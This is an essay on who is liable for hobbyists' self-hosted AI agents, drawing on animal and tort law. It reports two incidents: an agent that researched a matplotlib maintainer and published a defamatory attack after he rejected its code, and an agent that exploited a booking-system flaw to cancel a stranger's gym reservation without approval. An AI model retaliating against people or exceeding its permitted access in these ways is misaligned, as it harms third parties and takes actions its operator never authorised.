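# Who answers for a hobbyist's AI agent? Lessons from the law of animals and of hired contractors

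## What is a hobbyist's agent, and what harm can it do?

An AI agent is software built on a large language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Companies run agents in large numbers, but free software now lets individuals run them at home, often with little supervision. An agent's *operator* is the person who starts it, gives it accounts and instructions, and can switch it off. Some hobbyists' agents have harmed people who had no dealings with the operator. Tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for harm, is much older than such software, but it has rules for animals and hired workers, which also act on their own while someone else benefits. Whether those rules suit an agent depends on how the agent works and who controls each part of it.

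### How a self-hosted agent works

OpenClaw, the program behind both incidents described below, runs on the operator's own computer or a rented one and connects a language model to tools. The model itself can only take in text and produce text. OpenClaw sends it the operator's standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, a list of available tools and whatever has just happened, such as a message from the operator or a reply on a website. If the model's output contains a request to open a page or run a command, OpenClaw carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no further request. One short sentence from the operator can therefore set off dozens of actions, and the operator may see only the final message.

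According to *Agents Unleashed*, an overview of the software, OpenClaw's default models are Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but it also works with models from Google, OpenAI, Moonshot and others. Some models run in the cloud, where the host may charge for each piece of text going in and out. Others run on the operator's own machine, where no outside company sees the traffic. Operators give orders through ordinary messaging services such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The agent gets its abilities from "skills", small add-on programs for tasks such as sending email or controlling the lights. Dozens come with the installation, and a public directory offers hundreds more contributed by users. Skills can also endanger the operator. According to Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*, a malicious skill could do far more damage than a normal application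 because OpenClaw can reach the computer's command line.

Plain text files hold the agent's standing instructions. The most important one in OpenClaw is SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh's series of blog posts about an agent that attacked him, quotes from the default version. The file includes advice to "be genuinely helpful" and "have opinions", and also the line "This file is yours to evolve." A model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the agent keeps its memory in files, including SOUL.md, that it reads at the start of each session and can rewrite. The agent may therefore change instructions that its operator wrote carefully only a month earlier.

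Two further features let an agent work while its operator is asleep. The first is a scheduled wake-up, or cron job, which starts a session at set times without anyone asking for it, so the agent can check its messages or look for new work. The second is a set of accounts in the agent's own name. With its own email address and site login, an agent can post, apply, book and complain like any other user, without necessarily revealing whose agent it is.

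### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers, including Shambaugh, maintain it. By early 2026, AI tools were flooding projects like this one with poor code, and the maintainers had adopted a rule that every new contribution must have a human behind it who can show that they understand it.

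In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make part of matplotlib run faster on GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and closed the proposal, a step he regarded as routine. Besides breaking the rule about humans, the proposal used up a task he had deliberately written up as an easy first job for new programmers. He says the write-up took longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

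The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". To write it, the agent had examined Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the wider internet for personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice, attributed his refusal to insecurity and a wish to protect "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. The agent also advertised the post to his colleagues. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the agent's comment in the matplotlib discussion, which included a link to the attack and the advice "Judge the code, not the coder." In another post, the agent recommended fighting back against discrimination. It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

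Shambaugh calls the attack "ineffectual" and worries more about what it would do to someone with less time and technical knowledge, or to a job applicant whose name an employer's AI looks up. Still, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to its blog rather than his. The technology news site Ars Technica then ran an article on the affair that attributed to him quotations he had never written. It withdrew the article and later admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

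The best evidence is the account's public activity record on GitHub. Shambaugh extracted it using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him, and found that the account had been active for 59 hours without a real break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. No human works that long without a real break, so the pattern is good evidence that software was operating the account. It is much weaker evidence of who gave the software what instructions, because GitHub doesn't record private messages between an operator and an agent.

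We have only the operator's word for the agent's setup and instructions. The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published long extracts. OpenClaw ran on a virtual machine (a sealed-off computer simulated inside another) with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator switched between several models from several providers, none of them named in Shambaugh's account, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in science-related projects, submit the fixes, set up scheduled reminders for nearly everything, and blog frequently about the work. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, and usually answered "you respond,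 dont ask me" when the agent passed on comments from other people.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional". One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator most likely left out a "not", because the sentence contradicts everything around it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

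The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. It opens by telling the agent it is important ("Your a scientific programming God!"), then urges it to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to push back against humans or AIs who "bully or intimidate" it, and to champion free speech. It forbids being "an asshole" and leaking private information, and declares everything else "fair game". No line tells the agent to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of jailbreaking, which is wording meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. It is uncertain who wrote the more combative lines. The spelling mistakes suggest a human, but the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added, and the agent could have added them itself.

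Shambaugh gives odds of 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. His evidence for the first is the speed of the research, the machine-like prose and the punctuation. The operator's statement has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones. But the operator is unverifiable, had every reason to play down their own part, and could have messaged the agent at any time in those 59 hours. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* was more sceptical, and held that the information then online was not enough to tell whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person posing as one. The activity record and the operator's statement make the 5% scenario hard to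 believe. No public evidence settles which of the other two is true, and Shambaugh's figures are one well-informed victim's estimate.

Shambaugh doesn't mention a lawsuit in any of his four posts. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. He had some clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, so the person a court would most want to hear from remains anonymous. At least one other agent has behaved similarly, though more mildly. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes Tom, an agent that blogged its complaints after Wikipedia's editors banned it.

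### The Melbourne gym waitlist

In the other incident, the operator has been publicly named and the loss was tiny. Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, is head of AI at the technology company Affinda and had been experimenting with OpenClaw connected to Claude, according to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, reported for the BBC that Bird wanted a place in a pilates class that was often overbooked and left the booking to the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the event to 30 April 2026 and gives the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The press covered it only in August, after a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC.

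The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to reserve classes well beyond the normal limit. Men's Fitness says weeks beyond it; Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says months. Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class, and the accounts differ on what he asked next. Axios says he asked the agent to move him up, while Men's Fitness and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* say he asked whether it could. Lawyers will care whether he gave the agent an order or asked it a question.

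The agent answered Bird only after it had acted. It reported that the booking system's API, the channel through which an app sends commands to a server, had "zero authorization checks on cancelling other people's reservations". A properly built server confirms that whoever sends a cancellation owns the booking. This one apparently did not, and the agent had tested the gap by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes its message: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that when Bird asked the agent to undo the cancellation, the system returned an error and the stranger lost their place.

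The evidence here is thinner than in the Rathbun case, even though nobody is hiding, because a gym's booking records aren't public as GitHub's are. The public has only Bird's own account and the messages the agent sent him. Language models sometimes report actions that never took place, though the failed attempt to restore the booking lends this report some support. Engadget got no reply from Anthropic or from the developer of the booking software. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* quotes Bird's blog post about the episode, in which he said of the agent: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." He has since deleted the post, and he declined to be interviewed by the BBC.

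The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, issued a notice the day after the report appeared. The notice, ASD (2026), relays the ABC's account and adds no new evidence. It calls the behaviour *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. According to the notice, Bird had not explicitly approved removing the other customer. Neither the notice nor the database entry mentions a legal claim.

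### Who controls what

Any claim over such an incident could involve five parties. The operator controls the most: the choice of model, the first version of the instructions, the accounts and passwords, the skills, the schedule, how often anyone checks on the agent, and the off switch. The operator does not choose the agent's individual actions. In both incidents, the operators say they learned of the harmful action afterwards.

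The *model developer*, the company or group that trained the language model, determines what the model will refuse to do. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also monitor traffic and close accounts. Once someone has downloaded a model to a home computer, the developer can do neither. Whoever writes the agent software sets its defaults, such as the wording of the first SOUL.md and whether the program asks permission before acting. Their control also weakens after release. Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw had already spread to hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and that no central body can shut these agents down.

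The *platform* is the site or service on which the agent acts. It controls who can open an account and what an account can do, and it usually holds the only neutral record of what happened. The victim controls very little. Shambaugh could at least refuse the code and publish a reply, but the first person on the gym's waitlist had no part in the events.

| Party | Rathbun incident | Melbourne gym incident |
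|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anonymous | Andrew Bird |
| Model developer | Several, not named | Anthropic |
| Author of the agent software | Peter Steinberger (OpenClaw) | Peter Steinberger (OpenClaw) |
| Platform | GitHub, host of both the project and the agent's blog | The gym and the maker of its booking software |
| Victim | Scott Shambaugh | The member in first place on the waitlist |

### Three forms of liability

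In England, Australia, the United States and other common-law countries, where much of the law comes from judges' decisions, a victim needs a recognised legal ground to claim compensation. Showing that someone controlled the thing that did the harm is not enough. Some wrongs, such as defamation, have their own rules, but most claims for accidental harm rest on one of three basic forms of liability.

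*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a householder puts a flowerpot on a narrow windowsill above the street, and an ordinary gust of wind blows it onto a parked car. The car's owner must show that the householder owed a duty of care to people in the street, that a reasonable person would have secured or moved the pot, that this failure caused the damage, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. The owner must show that each point is more likely than not. If the householder had bolted the pot down properly and a freak storm had torn it loose, the owner would have no claim. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, so a householder who had never thought about wind would still be liable.

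*Vicarious liability* makes one person answer for a wrong that another has committed. If a bakery's driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while delivering bread, the bakery must pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well and kept the van in perfect order. The rule applies only if the relationship is of the right kind, with employment as the standard case, and the wrong is closely enough connected with the work. If the same driver starts a fight on holiday, the bakery owes nothing. The driver remains liable to the cyclist too, and the bakery is liable only if the driver did something for which the cyclist could sue.

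Under *strict liability*, unlike negligence, the victim need not prove that the defendant was careless. If a new kettle has faulty wiring and burns its buyer, the manufacturer in many countries must pay for the injury even if its factory inspected every kettle with all possible care. The buyer must still prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, and the manufacturer may have defences. Because strict liability can fall on people who did nothing wrong, courts and legislatures limit it to particular classes of case. Defective products are a fairly modern class. A much older one covers the keepers of animals, but only for some animals and some bites.

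## When must the keeper of an animal pay for what it does?

The common law has long treated wild and domestic animals differently. An animal's keeper is the person the law holds responsible for it, usually its owner or possessor. Keepers of wild animals must pay for the harm their animals do, however careful they have been. Keepers of domestic animals, such as dogs or cows, must pay regardless of care only if they knew that the particular animal was dangerous in a way unusual for its kind. Otherwise, a claim must rest on the keeper's carelessness. Legislatures in England, Germany, France and many American states have since changed when keepers must pay regardless of care, and their rules differ.

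### Wild animals and known dangerous tendencies

American courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law. It is written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, and binds nobody until a court adopts it. Section 22, reprinted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, treats an animal as wild if people have not generally domesticated its category and such animals are likely to injure someone unless restrained. A tiger is therefore wild, but a tortoise is not, because it is unlikely to injure anyone. Keepers of wild animals are liable for the injuries those animals cause, whatever precautions they take. California's model jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2003), makes them responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their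 animals".

The keeper doesn't pay for every accident involving the animal. Under the model instructions in Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), the injury must come from a dangerous tendency characteristic of that kind of animal, or one the keeper has reason to know of. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) quotes an illustration from the previous Restatement. Someone who leads a tame bear along a road must pay anyone it mauls. But if the bear escapes and falls asleep on the road, and a careful driver runs into it on a dark night, it does the same damage a fallen tree would, so the keeper owes nothing unless carelessness let it out.

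Section 23 covers all other animals. The owner or possessor is strictly liable for harm that results from an animal's dangerous tendencies if those tendencies are abnormal for its category and the owner or possessor knows or has reason to know of them. Lawyers call the knowledge requirement *scienter*, Latin for "knowingly". For example, a keeper who knows that a dog bites strangers is strictly liable if the dog bites one, but not if a cyclist falls over the dog while it sleeps.

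A badly injured claimant can lose because of the words "abnormal for its category", as Jay Rhodes did in the Washington Court of Appeals' *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015). His friend and neighbour Rodney MacHugh, who had bred sheep for over thirty years, bought a young ram and kept it on Rhodes's land. MacHugh chose it as the friendliest of three the seller had bottle-fed, and Rhodes used to pet it. Then MacHugh put ewes in the pasture. When Rhodes, who was 82, went to turn on his sprinklers, the ram knocked him down and butted him for as long as half an hour, until a neighbour distracted it. Rhodes spent 16 days in hospital with a concussion, five broken ribs, and a broken sternum and shoulder.

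Rhodes refused to accuse his friend of negligence, so his whole case depended on strict liability. He argued that everyone knows rams are dangerous, but the court counted this against him because such danger is normal in rams. MacHugh knew of nothing unusual about this one, and the temper that makes a ram dangerous is tied to its usefulness for breeding. Rhodes also relied on a comment in the newest Restatement, which suggests that courts might one day treat particular sexes or breeds as separate categories. The judges declined to do so, noting that negligence law already requires more care from the keeper of a ram than from the keeper of a ewe. The case shows that the outcome can depend on whether an aggressive ram is compared with other rams or with sheep in general, among which it would be abnormal.

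Section 21 sets a separate, stricter rule for trespassing livestock. If a cow wanders into a neighbour's field, its owner must pay for the physical harm it does there, even if the owner was careful and knew of no dangerous tendency in the cow. The rule does not cover dogs, cats or collisions on the highway. Simons reports that the Institute excluded highway collisions partly because the driver's conduct also contributes to the accident.

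### Does every dog get one free bite?

The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable for the harm it does only if the keeper knew of the danger. People often sum up this rule by saying that a dog is entitled to one free bite. LawShelf's online lesson *Injury Inflicted by Animals* defines the "one free bite rule" as a doctrine that protects an owner from strict liability if the dog has never bitten anyone before. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a previous bite is only one way to prove that the keeper knew.

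One example is *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 2025. Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was handing a package to Stephen Goodfellow on his porch in December 2018 when his 70-pound dog slipped past him, lunged towards her neck and bit her shoulder. She needed several operations. Goodfellow testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers swore that it used to snarl, slam its head into the window and try to bite them through the glass, loudly enough for anyone at home to notice. The lower courts dismissed the claim without a trial because nobody had shown that the owners were at home when the dog behaved this way.

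New York's highest court disagreed. A dog's habit of growling, snapping or baring its teeth can be enough to put its owner on notice, even if the dog has never bitten anyone, and a jury could find that the Goodfellows should have known their dog behaved this way. The court also let Flanders sue in negligence, which New York had forbidden since *Bard v. Jahnke* in 2006. In that case, a roaming bull crushed a carpenter whom nobody had warned about it. The court held that he could sue the bull's owner only in strict liability, which requires that the owner knew or should have known the animal was dangerous.

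Over the next two decades judges made one exception after another. A driver who hit a stray cow could sue in negligence, but someone hurt by a stray dog could not. Judges allowed the claim over the cow because otherwise farmers could neglect their fences without being liable. A veterinary clinic could be liable in negligence for an animal in its care, though the animal's owner could not. When a dog dragged a metal bicycle rack into a busy street, the person it struck had no negligence claim, a result the lower court found unsatisfactory. By 2015, 36 states expressly allowed such claims, and none of the others had expressly rejected them.

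The court overruled *Bard* in April 2025, without dissent. Its most persuasive reason was that owners who pay only for dangers they know or should know about have little reason to find out what their animals are like. An injured person in New York may now rely on strict liability, negligence or both. The court allowed the strict liability claim in *Flanders* to proceed towards trial and left the lower court to consider whether the evidence of negligence was strong enough, so the decision did not establish that the Goodfellows must pay.

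According to Simons, about half of US jurisdictions have statutes that drop the knowledge requirement for dog bites, making the owner strictly liable even for the first bite of a previously peaceful dog. Washington's statute applies if the victim was in a public place or lawfully in a private one. Rhodes was standing in his own pasture, so he would have met that condition if his friend's dog had bitten him, but a ram injured him and he recovered nothing.

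### The Animals Act 1971 and the Devon horses

In England and Wales, Parliament replaced the common-law rules on wild animals and animals known to be dangerous with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under section 2, liability depends first on whether the animal belongs to a dangerous species. Section 6(2) defines a species as dangerous if people in the British Isles do not commonly domesticate it and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do is likely to be severe. Subject to a few defences, the keeper of such an animal must pay for any damage it causes, even if the keeper took care and did not know it was dangerous.

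For all other species, section 2(2) sets three conditions, and the claimant must meet every one. Judges have disliked the wording for decades. They have called it "oracular and opaque" and "grotesque" (Deka Chambers, 2021). The leading case arose from an accident in Devon in August 1996. Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home on a dual carriageway after midnight when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. Something had terrified that horse and two others in the field where a couple named Henley kept them, though nobody ever learned what. The horses pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, trampled through tall bracken and ran for about a mile before they reached the main road.

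The trial judge found that the Henleys had not been negligent. Mirvahedy did not contest that finding before the Court of Appeal in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001) and relied only on the Act. He won, and the Henleys appealed to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003).

Condition (a) is met if the animal, unless restrained, was likely to cause the kind of damage that occurred, or if any such damage was likely to be severe. The second alternative matters most for large animals. A horse may be unlikely to hit a car, but if it does, someone will probably be badly hurt. Both sides accepted that Mirvahedy had met this condition.

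Condition (b) requires the likelihood or severity of the damage to be due to characteristics that animals of the same species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances". The first half resembles the American rule and would cover a horse that attacks people without cause. It could not help Mirvahedy, because any horse may bolt if it is frightened enough. The case therefore depended on whether the second half could. One reading is that behaviour normal for a panicking horse cannot count as abnormal. The other is that horses do not normally crash through fences, and a trait that appears only in special circumstances counts even if every horse would show it in those circumstances.

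The judges chose the second reading by three votes to two, according to Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses*, so the Henleys had to pay even though they had fenced the field adequately. Under this reading, strict liability also covers many normal animals, such as a gentle dog that snaps at strangers only while she has puppies. An English court might well have been more favourable to Rhodes's claim, since a ram that turns aggressive once ewes arrive arguably shows a trait found only at particular times.

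Condition (b) still excludes some dangers. In *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, Lord Nicholls, one of the majority, gave the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury is likely to be severe, so the accident meets condition (a), but it may fail condition (b), because cows are heavy at all times. The special characteristic must also have caused the damage. Horse & Hound reported a later case in which horses had escaped over a collapsed fence and one was probably standing calmly in the road when a vehicle hit it. A horse in that position is much like the sleeping bear, because panic did not cause the collision, whatever had startled the horse earlier.

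Condition (c) requires that the keeper knew of the characteristics in question, and the trial judge found that the Henleys did. The Act also attributes some other people's knowledge to the keeper. An employee's knowledge counts if the employee had charge of the animal at the time, so a farmer cannot escape liability on the ground that only the stable hand in charge of the horse knew that it kicked. A child's knowledge counts if the child is under sixteen, is also a keeper of the animal, and lives in a household that the defendant heads.

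### Pets and working animals in Germany and France

In German law, a keeper's liability depends partly on what the animal is used for. Under section 833 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, the keeper must pay if an animal kills or injures a person or damages a thing. The only exception is for a domestic animal that serves the keeper's occupation, economic activity or subsistence, and the keeper must then prove either that they supervised it with reasonable care or that the damage would have happened even with such care. A farmer with a well-guarded herd may therefore avoid paying for an injury that the owner of an equally well-guarded pet would have to pay for.

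*Rewilding in Germany* (2026), the Lifescape Project's guide for conservation groups, explains that German lawyers call the two groups "useful" and "luxury" animals. Guide dogs and police horses are useful. Luxury animals include household pets and hobby horses, but also red deer on a commercial deer farm, because the exception covers only domestic species. The rule applies only if the harm comes from the animal's own unpredictable behaviour, such as a kick to a vet during treatment. In a 1902 case, carriage horses that merely followed the coachman's instructions did not trigger the rule, although the coachman might still have been negligent.

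France has a simpler rule. Article 1243 of the *Code civil* makes an animal's owner, or whoever is using it at the time, liable for the harm it does. The rule applies to wild and tame animals alike, whether or not the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces the 1804 text, which has the same wording under a different article number. Keepers cannot escape liability by proving that they took care. According to a course by UNJF, a French provider of online law teaching, they escape it only by proving *force majeure* (an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or resisted) or an equally unforeseeable and irresistible act by the victim or a third party.

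A single case shows the differences. Suppose a family's dog, which has never shown aggression, gets out of a properly fenced garden and bites a passer-by. In an American state without a dog-bite statute, the family probably owes nothing. The same is true in England, unless the family knew the dog was likely to bite in such a situation. The family must pay in Washington, Germany and France. If the dog were a German farmer's sheepdog, the result would depend on whether the farmer could prove reasonable supervision.

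### Lost, escaped and abandoned animals

Under English law, the keeper of an animal remains responsible for it after it escapes, despite having lost all control over it. Section 6 of the Animals Act defines a keeper as anyone who owns or possesses the animal, or the head of a household in which a child under sixteen does. If nobody owns or possesses the animal any longer, the last keeper remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. For example, an owner who abandons a dog in the countryside is still its keeper when it bites a walker the following week.

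A stranger who adopts the dog takes over the responsibility, but someone who takes it in only to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not. The Act therefore does not deter rescuers. An animal can also have several keepers at once. If someone steals a dog, the thief becomes a keeper by possessing it, and the owner remains one by owning it.

The French rule expressly covers animals that have strayed or escaped. In Germany, according to the Lifescape Project, the keeper remains liable after an escape because the risk of escape is part of the danger an animal poses. The keeper may have to pay even if an outsider deliberately opened the gate, because the keeper should have secured it. To identify the keeper, German courts consider who has lasting power to decide the animal's fate, who uses it in their own interest, and who pays for its food, upkeep and insurance. Temporary custody doesn't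 change who the keeper is, so a dog sitter doesn't become one. Anyone who agrees to supervise an animal for its keeper may also be liable, but can avoid liability by proving they took reasonable care.

German courts considered how long this responsibility lasts in a case about a herd of European bison, which a conservation association had released on a trial basis. The bison roamed freely and damaged private property. The association said it did not intend to recapture them, but the Federal Court of Justice held in 2019 that they remained its animals until the trial ended in a final release. The conditions for a final release were never met, and in 2021 the regional court in Hamm held the association liable for the damage. The Hamm court had said earlier that liability could not fairly last for ever, but no court has said exactly when it ends. Pet owners have even less chance of giving up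 responsibility, because animal protection law forbids abandoning an animal in a way that exposes it to suffering, and a declaration of abandonment that breaks this law has no effect.

### What the keeper can say in defence

A keeper may still pay less, or nothing, if the injured person was at fault, most simply by provoking the animal. Under section 5 of the Animals Act, the keeper owes nothing if the damage was wholly the victim's fault, as it might be if someone beat a tethered dog until it bit. If the victim was only partly to blame, the court reduces the award. American courts that follow section 25 of the Restatement do the same. The Lifescape Project gives the German example of a person who throws a rock at a horse and gets kicked.

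Trespassers have weaker claims. In England, the keeper of an animal kept on the premises is not strictly liable to a trespasser unless the keeper was unreasonably using it as a guard. The keeper of a family pet that bites a burglar is therefore not strictly liable, but someone who used a tiger as a guard probably would be. In the United States, the South Carolina Bar (2019) notes that strict liability for a known dangerous animal does not extend to trespassers.

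The rules on accepted risk vary more. Under the Animals Act, people who voluntarily accepted the risk cannot rely on strict liability, but a keeper's employees do not count as accepting the ordinary risks of their job, so a groom injured by the employer's horse can still claim. Under the American rule, in section 24 of the Restatement, a person who comes near the animal to gain something from it must prove negligence. If a zoo's lion escapes and injures someone living nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but a paying visitor chose to be near lions and must prove that the zoo was negligent. The same applies to vets, groomers and riders.

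French courts no longer accept this defence at all. According to the explanatory text of a bill in the Assemblée nationale, breeders and organisers of the traditional bull-running festivals in southern France must therefore pay for injuries to participants even if nobody was careless, which threatens the festivals. The bill's sponsors argued that many local events might not survive.

### Why should a careful keeper pay?

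Lord Nicholls set out two opposing views in *Mirvahedy*, though he thought it was for Parliament to choose between them. One is that keepers should bear the risk of an animal they know can be dangerous, because they chose to keep it. The other is that ordinary animals are part of country life, so everyone must put up with ordinary accidents unless someone was careless.

The American Law Institute's main reason for strict liability is that some keepers impose a risk on neighbours who impose nothing similar in return. So many households have a dog or a cat that the small risks roughly cancel out, but very few keep a tiger or a dog they know to be vicious. The owner also enjoys the animal's company, a benefit the neighbours don't share. For the same reason, strict liability does not protect zoo visitors, who do share the benefit.

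Another argument for strict liability is based on control. *The House of Lords and the Animals Act: Closing the Stable Door* (2003), a Cambridge Law Journal note on the case, says that one might expect strict liability where keepers can control the risk much better than potential victims can, as with exotic animals that the public knows little about. The keeper can build a higher fence or decide not to have the animal. Negligence law handles the second choice badly, because courts are reluctant to rule that merely owning a particular animal was unreasonable. A keeper who must pay regardless of fault has a reason to consider whether the animal is worth keeping.

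Simons accepts most of these reasons but shows that they also apply to dogs with no history of biting. The owner of such a dog also gets a private benefit, and may also expose neighbours without dogs to a risk they do not impose in return. Anyone can foresee that a dog might bite. He therefore regards the knowledge requirement as arbitrary. The best defence of the requirement is that an owner who keeps a dog after learning that it is vicious has deliberately chosen to expose others to that danger. This defence is reasonable but limited, because it does not help the first victim, who was no better able to prevent the bite than the second.

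The Institute expressly rejected the idea that defendants should pay because they can spread the cost more easily. It noted that the defendant may be a small business and the victim may already have insurance. Simons suspects that judges have kept strict liability narrow because they find it easier to accept when its effects are modest. The legislatures that passed dog-bite statutes were evidently willing to extend it further.

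## Is an agent more like a pet, a dangerous dog or a wild animal?

Animal law appeals to writers on AI because it already makes people pay for the acts of something they own but do not fully control. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that when an object causes harm, modern law either traces responsibility to a person or treats the event as an act of God. Strict liability for owned animals is one way to trace responsibility to a person. Proposals to extend it to machines differ over which animal to use as the model, and the choice matters a good deal to the operator.

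### Proposals to treat machines as animals

"Robots as Animals" (2009), an early paper by the robotics researchers Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu, argues that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for its "negligent supervision", just as the owner of a domesticated animal is. *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on the legal scholar John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, quotes this as the paper's main claim. Negligence is the mildest of the animal rules, since the victim must prove carelessness. A follow-up paper in 2010 separated safe robots from dangerous ones and suggested that the dangerous ones might be banned or restricted, as dangerous dogs are.

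Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, draws on strict liability and the distinction between wild and domestic animals. Scherer suggests treating especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like a pet wolf, and systems that seem harmless or have a proven safety record like a Chihuahua. Relying on a safety record departs from animal law, where keeping a tiger for ten years without incident does not qualify its owner for the milder rule.

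Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed the most detailed recent scheme, the "canine agentic framework". Weinstock describes it in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, and *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives a later version. The framework sorts AI systems by dangerousness and "domesticity". Dangerousness depends partly on what a system can access, and access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. Domesticity is the system's tie to a responsible party, or how far anyone can control it. The framework draws on medieval English law, which, according to the group, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and tried to eliminate wolves.

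| Class | Danger | Responsible party | Example in Harvard Gazette | Example in Farrar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour | New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses false legal advice |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI | AI that helps rank emergency patients or drives a car |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about someone who had rejected its code | An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
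| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's crypto wallet | A future network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

These classes don't match those of animal law. A court calls a tiger wild because of its species, even when someone keeps it at home, and the keeper must pay for any mauling. In the canine framework, a wolf is by definition a system that nobody answers for, so a dangerous system with an owner is always a pit bull. The framework may help a regulator decide which systems to watch, but it gives a judge little help in deciding whether a careful owner must pay, which is the main question the animal rules settle.

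Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) stays closer to the law. It is mostly about crimes that agents might organise by hiring people online, but it also proposes a new statute adapted from the Animals Act 1971. The user would be the agent's keeper. An agent might count as a dangerous species if it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards, or ran on an open-source model that nobody had red-teamed (tested by trying to make it misbehave). The user would then be liable regardless of fault. Krook adds that the user must have known of the danger, and concedes that a user may not know of it if the agent has never misbehaved before.

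Krook seems to have merged two separate rules, since the Act requires knowledge only for species that are not dangerous. A statute could therefore list agents without safeguards, for example, as a dangerous species and drop the knowledge requirement for them. That would remove the difficulty Krook concedes, but only for the listed agents.

*Python Hunting*, by Stone and Stone, concerns harm that compensation cannot put right. It compares abandoned AI-driven machines, such as delivery robots and autonomous taxis, with the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into the Florida Everglades, where the snakes now threaten native species with extinction. Nobody can sue whoever released the first ones, because their identities are unknown. The article therefore draws ideas from wildlife regulation, including licences to produce or possess high-risk AI, a tag on every machine,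 kill switches, criminal penalties for uncontrolled release, and bounties. The comparison suits hobbyists' agents less well than it suits robots, because an agent, unlike a python that feeds itself, stops when its computer is switched off or when nobody pays for the model it runs on.

### What is an agent's species?

If an American court extended the animal rules to software, and accepted a damaged reputation or a lost gym place as the kind of harm they cover, it would first have to decide whether an agent counts as a wild animal. Agents are too new to be called domesticated. But an agent that sorts email or books appointments is unlikely to injure anyone, so, like a tortoise, it would not count as wild.

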